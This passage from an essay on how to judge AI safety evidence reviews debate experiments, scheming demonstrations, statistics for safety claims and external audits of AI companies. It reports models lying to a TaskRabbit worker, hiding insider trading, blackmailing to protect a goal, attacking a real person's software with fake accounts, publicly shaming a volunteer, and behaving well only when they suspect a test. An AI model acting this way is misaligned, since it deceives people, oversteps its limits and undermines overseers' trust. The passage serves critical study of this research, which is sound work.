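|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
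| Person | 60% | 88% |

Accuracy also rose when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive models might have been better at deceiving the judge. But a verified quotation works much like a pixel in the digit experiment, since it gives the judge missing information that neither debater can fake. This situation differs from that of a judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning, or a person who supervises a system much cleverer than they are.

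Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind tested that difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images to stories like the earlier ones, and used language models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. On the stories, which the judge could not read, debate also beat the judge working alone. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results of that comparison were mixed.

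Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant gets half the questions right, the same as guessing, so a consultant can leave a judge worse off than having no adviser. Comparing debate with a judge working alone is a better test of whether debate is worth using, and by that test, the results on stories had made debate look more widely useful than it was.

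Later work tested harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with firm beliefs judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser, and the gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight games go when one side is stronger, and used a theory to extend the results. For a gap of 400 points on a scale like Arena's, they estimated that the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, one of which was finding a hidden fault in a program.

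Researchers had also found a weakness in the theory of debate, called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into a hundred steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step either, and has a 1% chance of picking it at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed new rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computation than the dishonest one uses. The proof assumes that small errors in judging the steps don't change the answer too much, which may or may not be true of real arguments.

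### The case for small first tests

Supporters of debate never expected the experiment with handwritten digits to settle whether the method works. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued for testing debate with people in every role, well before AI systems were strong enough to need it. A small test takes few resources, the experimenter knows the right answers, and a design that fails on digits or short stories probably isn't worth trying on anything harder. The discovery of obfuscated arguments supports this approach, because researchers found the problem in small trials with human debaters, when nobody was relying on debate to supervise anything.

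The same is true of the image defences. Their claims covered small photographs and an exact limit on how much an attacker could change each pixel, so Athalye and colleagues could show within months that most of one conference's defences failed. A vaguer claim about a more ambitious problem might have taken much longer to refute.

Small tests still need a theory that predicts large-scale results from small ones, which Michie's comparison of robots to wind tunnels lacked. Debate has at least the beginnings of one in the PSPACE argument, which is more than SHRDLU had, but that argument assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final point. The experiments with stories and mathematics tested how much of it holds when debaters and judges are imperfect. So far, that depends mostly on whether the debaters can show the judge something that the judge could not otherwise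 see and that neither debater can fake.

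## Demonstrations of AI misbehaviour

People who warn about AI also rely on examples they chose themselves. In the best-known ones, a language model lies, cheats or threatens someone, usually in a situation researchers set up. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compared this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They questioned the evidence that models "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals people did not intend. They did not argue that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

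### What Nim's full record showed

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have been inventing a name for it, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. To find out, someone would need to know how often she produced pairs of signs that made no sense, but the researchers had mostly written down the feats that impressed them.

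The psychologist Herb Terrace began with equally high hopes for his own chimp, Nim Chimpsky. Unlike the other researchers, he recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. He found from the recordings that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got a treat. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results in 1979.

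Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research repeats four faults of the ape studies:

- It relies on anecdotes.
- Many studies have no hypothesis and no control condition, a version of the test that differs only in the suspected cause.
- Researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- They describe results in mentalistic words, such as "pretending" and "willing", that the evidence doesn't justify.

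One study found that models underperform on tests when told to. Without a further control, this shows only that models follow instructions. As for theory, researchers often give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing its work and shutting itself down, and report how often it picks the alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver just as much between two desserts if told to recommend one and then told that the other was better. Their complaint about wording resembles McDermott's about wishful mnemonics.

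They also distinguish capability from propensity. A model has the capability to deceive if it can do so when told to. Its propensity is how readily it deceives people without being told to.

### The worker on TaskRabbit

OpenAI's 2023 safety report on GPT-4 included an excerpt from a test by ARC Evals (later renamed METR). In the short version of the story that spread, such as Boing Boing's (2023), GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, said it had a vision impairment, and got the answer to the CAPTCHA.

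ARC Evals later published a longer, redacted transcript, which shows who contributed what:

| The researchers supplied | GPT-4 supplied |
|---|---|
| The task of hiring a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service | The job description and the choice of worker |
| A TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The messages to the worker |
| All the web browsing, which a researcher did by hand and described in text | The commands for what to click and type |
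| One line of reasoning, which reminded the model that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs | The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the lie about its eyesight |

Summerfield and colleagues said that outsiders could not check whether the researcher had hinted at lying, because the transcript was not public. The redacted version allows a partial check. It contains no instruction to lie, but ARC Evals removed the exact wording of some prompts, and giving GPT-4 a "fake name" may have suggested that concealment was acceptable. The transcript also shows that the plan failed. The worker solved one CAPTCHA before asking the question and another afterwards, but the second had expired by then, and the researcher ended the test.

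ARC Evals deliberately helped the model because it wanted to see what slightly better models might do. In its later report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), people stepped in only to get past a model's refusals.

The transcript is good evidence that GPT-4 could make up a lie to get a task done, without anyone suggesting the lie, but poor evidence that it could have carried out the plan alone. It is also almost no evidence of how prone GPT-4 was to lie, because ARC Evals published one conversation and no count of how often GPT-4 told the truth in others like it.

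### An insider tip

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had a model manage a share portfolio for an imaginary company. Its manager emailed to say the company was doing badly and needed better results, and a colleague passed on an insider tip. When the model later reported to the manager, it sometimes hid the real reason for its trade. It wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using inside information.

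According to Summerfield and colleagues, the three researchers wrote that they had studied a single example, drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice, and would "treat this as an existence proof". The complaint about anecdotes therefore applies less to their paper than to people who cited it as more than an existence proof.

Later researchers turned the scenario into a test with a fixed marking rule. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), a language model reads only the final report to the manager. It marks the report as honest if the report mentions that some of the information was not public, and as deceptive otherwise. Anyone can apply this rule to hundreds of runs and compare models, which they can't do with a striking quotation. But the rule also marks a report as deceptive if it only leaves out the tip. Summerfield and colleagues objected when a similar study treated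 an omission as deception, because the model might not have thought there was anything to disclose. The test also measures behaviour in only one situation, however many times it is run.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a stress test of 16 leading models in simulated companies. *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the models could read company emails and send messages on their own. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The best-known result came from a scenario in which the model could protect its goal by threatening to expose an employee's affair. Fortune covered it under the headline *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025).

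The words "up to" matter because 96% was the highest of many rates, and a headline built on it has the same bias as a paper that prints the best of many outputs. The rate also applies only to the scenario that produced it. Summerfield and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They write that Anthropic "admit" this, which is a little unfair because Anthropic had presented the work as a stress test. Anthropic's stated conclusion was also modest. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes the researchers as advising caution about giving models sensitive information with "minimal human oversight".

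To get from such a result to the rate of blackmail in ordinary use, one would need to know how often each kind of situation comes up:

P(blackmail) = Σ P(situation) · P(blackmail | situation)

Anthropic's scenario gives the rate of misbehaviour in one situation, which Anthropic designed to make that rate high. How often such situations occur is unknown, and so are the rates in all other situations.

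### The case for alarming examples

Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that they are often looking for a counterexample rather than estimating a rate. If a developer says that its model always follows its rules, one sound counterexample refutes the claim, even without a control group. The blackmail study is strong evidence of this kind because it showed that a safety-trained model could still resort to blackmail under pressure.

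A single case can also establish a capability if the behaviour is too elaborate to be an accident. Summerfield and colleagues compare an isolated incident to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. That comparison suits a single wrong answer better than it suits the TaskRabbit lie, because GPT-4 invented an excuse that fitted the worker's question. Claims about propensity still need controls, since researchers can get a model to do almost anything by asking.

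Defenders can add that even very rare misbehaviour matters when people use models on a huge scale. Suppose one task in ten million puts a model in a position like the one in Anthropic's scenario, and the model then resorts to blackmail 96% of the time. If it handled a billion tasks a day, it would blackmail about 96 people a day. Summerfield and colleagues answer that high stakes are no reason to lower the standard of evidence, and that weak studies could discredit the whole field. Both points can be right, because a company can take precautions against a 1% risk without anyone claiming that the risk is 50%.

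A contrived scenario can also give early warning. Few companies in 2025 let a model handle confidential email unsupervised, so researchers had to invent the situation to learn what might happen. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with chimpanzee research fails here, because models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. They accept that publishing early, before running every control, is sometimes right, but think the field had put too much weight on speed.

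They are less worried by a model that schemes only because its instructions imply that it should, since people can tell an obedient model to do something else. This is reassuring only if the people in charge mean well and notice what their instructions imply. Blackmail also harms the victim just as much when the model is playing a part.

In discussing wording, Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster on stage without behaving like one at home. A defender could accept this and still care how the model behaves in a role, because most users meet it in the role of a helpful assistant. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs, and Summerfield and colleagues mention them in their own account of it. They make a stronger case when they ask for separate evidence that a model has an accurate picture of the facts it misstates.

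### Adding the missing controls

Some of the later work came from the same institute. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, set out to answer the criticisms with a study whose questions and analysis they had registered in advance. They built 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They then varied 12 features of each setting independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. A statistical model estimated the effect of each feature:

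log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of misbehaviour, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each c is the estimated effect of one feature. Effects are measured as changes in odds, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%.

In the first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' settings, the models typically never misbehaved. The team had to revise the settings until the models did, and warned that this can make irrelevant features look like causes. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version of a scenario, whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. A researcher who tries 50 versions with a threat, running each 20 times, has about a 55% chance of finding at least one in which the model misbehaves four or more times, a rate of at least 20%. If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and reruns it, the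 rate will probably fall back to around 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. To reduce this problem, the team tested their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

Giving a model a goal, or putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where these features had a clear effect. This supports the blackmail study's finding that conflict matters. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating how to achieve their goals, although the cues about whether misbehaviour would work were subtle. Telling models not to act in ways people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects.

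Some of the misbehaviour was mild, and a reader who saw only the count would imagine something worse. In one setting, a user asked the model to send an urgent email objecting to a purchase, and recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined a related finding, that a model trained to write insecure computer code may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It reports that the effect also appeared on a set of 48 questions that researchers had fixed in advance, but the misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the original questions. The paper suggests that the choice of questions explains the gap.

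Researchers have also looked for misbehaviour and not found it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave four models chances to sabotage safety research inside a simulated AI company. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Two of the models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused the work openly. Both could tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they might have behaved well because they suspected a test. Even if the models had not suspected a test, 300 clean runs on a fair sample of tasks would leave a true sabotage rate of up to about 1% plausible.

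*SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether a model schemes without being told to (propensity) and whether it succeeds at scheming when given guidance (capability).

### Incidents in ordinary use

None of these studies could show how often models misbehave outside a test. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which a model seemed to deceive or disobey its user. A language model scored the posts from 0 to 9 for how strongly they suggested scheming. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the search found 698 separate incidents that scored 5 or more. The monthly number of these incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed a looser first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

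In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming the volunteer by name. Its owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. The case shows that an agent in ordinary use can publicly attack someone who blocks its work. But the post wasn't covert, so it doesn't meet Shaffer Shane and colleagues' definition of scheming. They call such cases "scheming-related".

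The count can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks people gave to agents in those months. If that number also grew 4.9 times, a task was no more likely to lead to an incident in March than in October. People also post what surprises them, much as the Gardners noted Washoe's best signs. The 698 incidents are therefore good evidence that models sometimes do in real use what researchers had seen in tests, but weak evidence of how often they do so.

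### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It used several false accounts, and in its reasoning it described its target as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the situation in a safe simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the target was real and off limits. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A demonstration showing only the model's answers would have been falsely reassuring.

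The team then wrote 100 new scenarios of the same general kind and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% of runs or fewer. These rates apply to difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts have already failed, not to everyday use.

The low rates are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had thought they were real.

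A model's statement that its surroundings are fake is weak evidence that it would behave better in real ones. In this incident, Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. This weakens the sceptic's objection that a model that misbehaves in a simulation does so because it knows nobody will get hurt.

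The incident greatly strengthened the claim that models will harm outsiders without being asked to, but gave less support to the claim that they do so to protect themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, and that its training may have rewarded reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let it continue. They could not test this because they lacked the necessary details of its training.

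## Standards for judging an alignment proposal

In most of the cases so far, the researchers could have prevented the misunderstanding by reporting something they already knew or by running one more test. Each of the eight standards below comes from such a case. They apply equally to methods for making AI systems safer and to demonstrations that a system is dangerous.

1. State the kind of claim and its range. Winograd's claim that SHRDLU handled normal English was too loose for any result to contradict it. Authors should say whether they are making an existence, rate or worst-case claim, and for which models, users and requests.
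2. Report the denominator. OpenAI's total of about 4,000 problems let mathematicians estimate their own chances with its model. The count should include discarded versions of a method, like those Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.
3. Let other people choose the test cases. Parnas repeatedly broke a drawing program that had worked when its author demonstrated it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic wrote that no single team could explore "the full space of productive evaluation ideas", as VentureBeat reported.
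4. Publish random outputs as well as selected ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, so readers could compare the unicorn story with the model's usual writing.
5. Change the inputs in ways that should leave the answer alone or alter it predictably. Ullman's transparent bag of popcorn exposed a shortcut that Kosinski's original stories could not.
6. Compare the method with the simplest alternative. Sparse autoencoders looked useful for steering models until tests on AxBench showed that asking in the prompt worked much better.
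7. Disclose all human help. A researcher did GPT-4's web browsing by hand in the TaskRabbit test, and the short version of the story left this out.
8. Have skilled people who know how the method works search for failures. The developers of the image defences had attacked their own work and missed weaknesses that Athalye and colleagues found by studying how each defence worked.

Many safety claims are too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls AI companies' current claims about losing control of their systems "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, readers can't judge how well they investigated.

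### What a run without failures can rule out

Suppose outsiders draw n cases at random from the range in the claim, and the method passes every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, find the value at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

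| Random trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Twenty successes could come from a method that fails one time in seven, since such a method would pass all twenty trials about 5% of the time. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one failure would need about 47,000 trials to support a claim that the method fails at most once in 10,000.

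Counts are just as useful when a test goes badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the model's rate of such actions in that kind of test was probably between 10% and 36%. A description of only the worst run would have been consistent with almost any rate.

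### When the limit does not hold

The formula assumes that every trial had a fair chance of revealing a failure. Hand-picked cases break this assumption because the author may have dropped the failures or never written the kind of prompts that cause them.

A very large sample can also miss a whole category of cases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other people's computer systems during security tests. It found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million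 for Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The extra transcripts helped mainly because they covered kinds of work that the first scan had left out.

The limit also doesn't hold under deliberate attack. Suppose only one possible request in a billion makes a model misbehave. A random test of 30,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who understands the method might find it directly. Attackers can also keep trying until they find a rare failure.

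The limit also does not carry over to stronger models. The trials sample one model's behavior, and its successor may have abilities that the method was never tested on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Developers who want to keep a claim have to repeat the test on each new model or have a theory that predicts how the results will change.

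Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Suppose it recognises a share s of the test cases and always behaves in those, but misbehaves at rate r when it suspects nothing. Testers will then measure:

measured rate = (1 − s) · r

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, r, could be higher. If the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests, only the other 30 would measure r, which could still be as high as 10%. If it recognised all of them, the trials would place no limit on r. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models were shown transcripts and could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations well when asked.

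XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better in reruns because of improved training or because they detected the test. More trials of the same kind could not settle the disagreement. Testers can make detection less likely by using requests from real conversations.

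### A method for removing flattery

An invented example shows how the standards work together. A team publishes a paper called "Removing flattery from language models". They compute a steering vector from pairs of flattering and frank replies, and subtract it from the model's activations while the model writes. The paper prints 12 prompts asking the model what it thinks of a poem, an essay or a story. The ordinary model gushes every time, and the treated model points out real faults.

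Without further checks, the team can claim only that the treated model can give frank replies to these 12 prompts. If the team had drawn the prompts at random, 12 successes would limit the failure rate to 22%. But it wrote and selected them, so even that weak limit does not apply.

| Check | Result | What the team can claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its range | The team now claims that the treated model flatters at most 10% of people who show it their own writing and ask for an opinion | No more than before, but a test could now prove the new claim wrong |
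| Report the denominator | The team had tried 40 prompts and got frank replies to 34 | The method worked on 34 of the team's own 40 prompts |
| Let others choose the cases | On 300 random requests from users, the treated model flatters in 54 and the ordinary model in 135 | The method cuts flattery from 45% to 18% of such requests; the claim of 10% is false |
| Publish random outputs | Of 50 random replies from the treated model, 10 give no opinion at all | The method reduces flattery, but some of the replies that count as successes only avoid the question |
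| Change the inputs | The advantage of being the author falls from 2.1 marks out of ten to 0.6 | The model judges users' own work much more as it judges other people's |
| Compare with a simple method | With one extra sentence in the prompt, the ordinary model flatters in 57 of the 300 | The method does about as well as one sentence of instruction |
| Disclose human help | The team had adjusted the vector's strength by hand for each printed prompt | The 18% holds for one fixed strength; the printed replies also depended on a person's judgement |
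| Have skilled people search for failures | One kind of prompt brings flattery back in 41 of 50 attempts | The method reduces ordinary flattery but does not stop people who want praise from getting it |

To make the claim testable, the team has to define flattery before seeing the replies. Otherwise, the team could decide after reading each reply whether to call it flattering or merely kind. For example, two readers who don't know the author could give each piece of writing a mark out of ten, and a reply would count as flattering if it implied a mark at least two points higher than theirs.

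The figure of 34 out of 40 is probably too high even for prompts like the team's own. The team tried five strengths of the vector on those 40 prompts and kept the one that did best, so part of its success was luck. The 300 random requests don't have this problem because nobody used them to choose the strength. Given the margin of error, the true rate for such requests could be anywhere from about 14% to 23%, which is still above the 10% the team claimed.

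Reading random replies reveals a fault in the scoring. A reply such as "It depends on what you want from the poem" implies no mark, so it can't count as flattering under the rule. Someone who saw only the total would take it for a success. The 50 replies are too few to measure the share of evasive replies precisely, which could be anywhere from 10% to 34%, but they are enough to show that the team needs a second score for usefulness.

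To change the inputs, the testers ask the models to mark 100 pieces of writing out of ten, presenting each piece once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The ordinary model gives the user 2.1 marks more for the same text, and the treated model gives 0.6 more. A model that had become harsh about everything would also show a smaller difference, so the testers include some pieces that human readers mark four points higher. Both models raise their marks by about 2.5 points for these, so harshness does not explain the result.

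The extra sentence in the comparison is "Judge this as if a stranger had written it". The difference between 57 and 54 flattering replies could easily be due to chance. The team might answer that a user can argue a model out of an instruction but can't remove a vector. That would be a good reason to prefer the method, but it is a new claim that would have to be tested separately.

In the last check, three people read the team's code and spend a week looking for failures. They notice that the vector came from single replies, so they try prompts in which the user pastes in a glowing review before asking for an opinion. The treated model copies the review's tone and flatters the user in 41 of 50 attempts. If they had found nothing, the team could have claimed that three skilled people with full knowledge of the method failed to break it in a week. That would be far better evidence about determined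 users than the 300 random requests, though not proof.

All of these results come from one model. The team would need to repeat at least the random requests and the search for failures before claiming that the method works on a larger one.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

Researchers can also test the people who look for faults. In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an exercise in which they gave a language model an undesirable goal and had other people try to discover it. It went as follows:

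1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its objective when asked.
3. They found that it also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggested that it was pursuing high scores in general. This was a kind of flattery aimed at the grader.
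4. Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training then investigated the model.

Three teams found the objective. They searched the training data, analysed the model with sparse autoencoders and tried to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the objective.

The organisers could score the teams because they knew the right answer, as the referee does in a speech recognition contest. An investigator who examines an ordinary model and finds nothing wrong can't know whether there was anything to find. Exercises with planted faults are therefore one of the few ways to measure how good an investigation is.

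Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The fourth team's failure suggests that access matters, but it may also have been bad luck. The task may have been easier than a real investigation because the researchers had planted a single objective with an unusual and recognisable pattern, and because people in such an exercise have good reason to think there is something to find. Organisers could deal with the second problem by including models with no planted objective, which would also show how often investigators raise false alarms.

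### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For real models, outsiders have mostly reviewed the developer's own arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later argument by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, gave too few response options and asked for the kind of judgement that people often get wrong. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

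Anthropic's August 2026 report was more specific, dividing its case on misalignment into eight main claims. One was that the models covered were "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models lacked the ability to cause such harm. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

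If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause harm, its safety is not evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. METR also had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk when it came.

The review was also limited to evidence Anthropic had chosen, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from its internal report. That report contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. This is reassuring about the published review, but readers can't be as sure about reviews under such terms in general, because they might never learn of a vetoed one.

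METR had better access in the autumn, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

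This may be a good reason, but readers still have to take the verdict on trust, as Cotra warned. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR got this access through a new arrangement in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the information and share their conclusions. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but it can still require METR to remove information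 in certain narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having outside testers work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to get a model shortly before its release, when it was nearly final. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before outsiders see it.

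OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees tell them |
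| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

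According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

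Letting a company remove trade secrets from an assessor's report damages the evidence much less than letting it remove unfavorable results, which would turn the report into a set of hand-picked examples. But removing trade secrets can also remove unfavorable results, because the clearest evidence of a fault may reveal how the company trained the model.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one such model, but the public will learn only about released ones. The unreleased models may well be the most capable and the least tested, so good public results would be weak evidence about them. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also takes no payment, and it will publish which requests for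 access OpenAI granted and refused, so readers can compare what the assessors saw with what they asked to see.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees helps investigators find things they had not thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had invited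 credible assessors at all, but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

OpenAI and Anthropic still chose their own assessors, and OpenAI decides what each may examine. The arrangement only partly meets the standard that others should choose the test cases. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities within the agreed training run, but it did not pick the run. The arrangement comes closer to meeting the standard that skilled people who know the method should search for failures, because the assessors can examine training records that no outsider could see before.

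### What early ideas need

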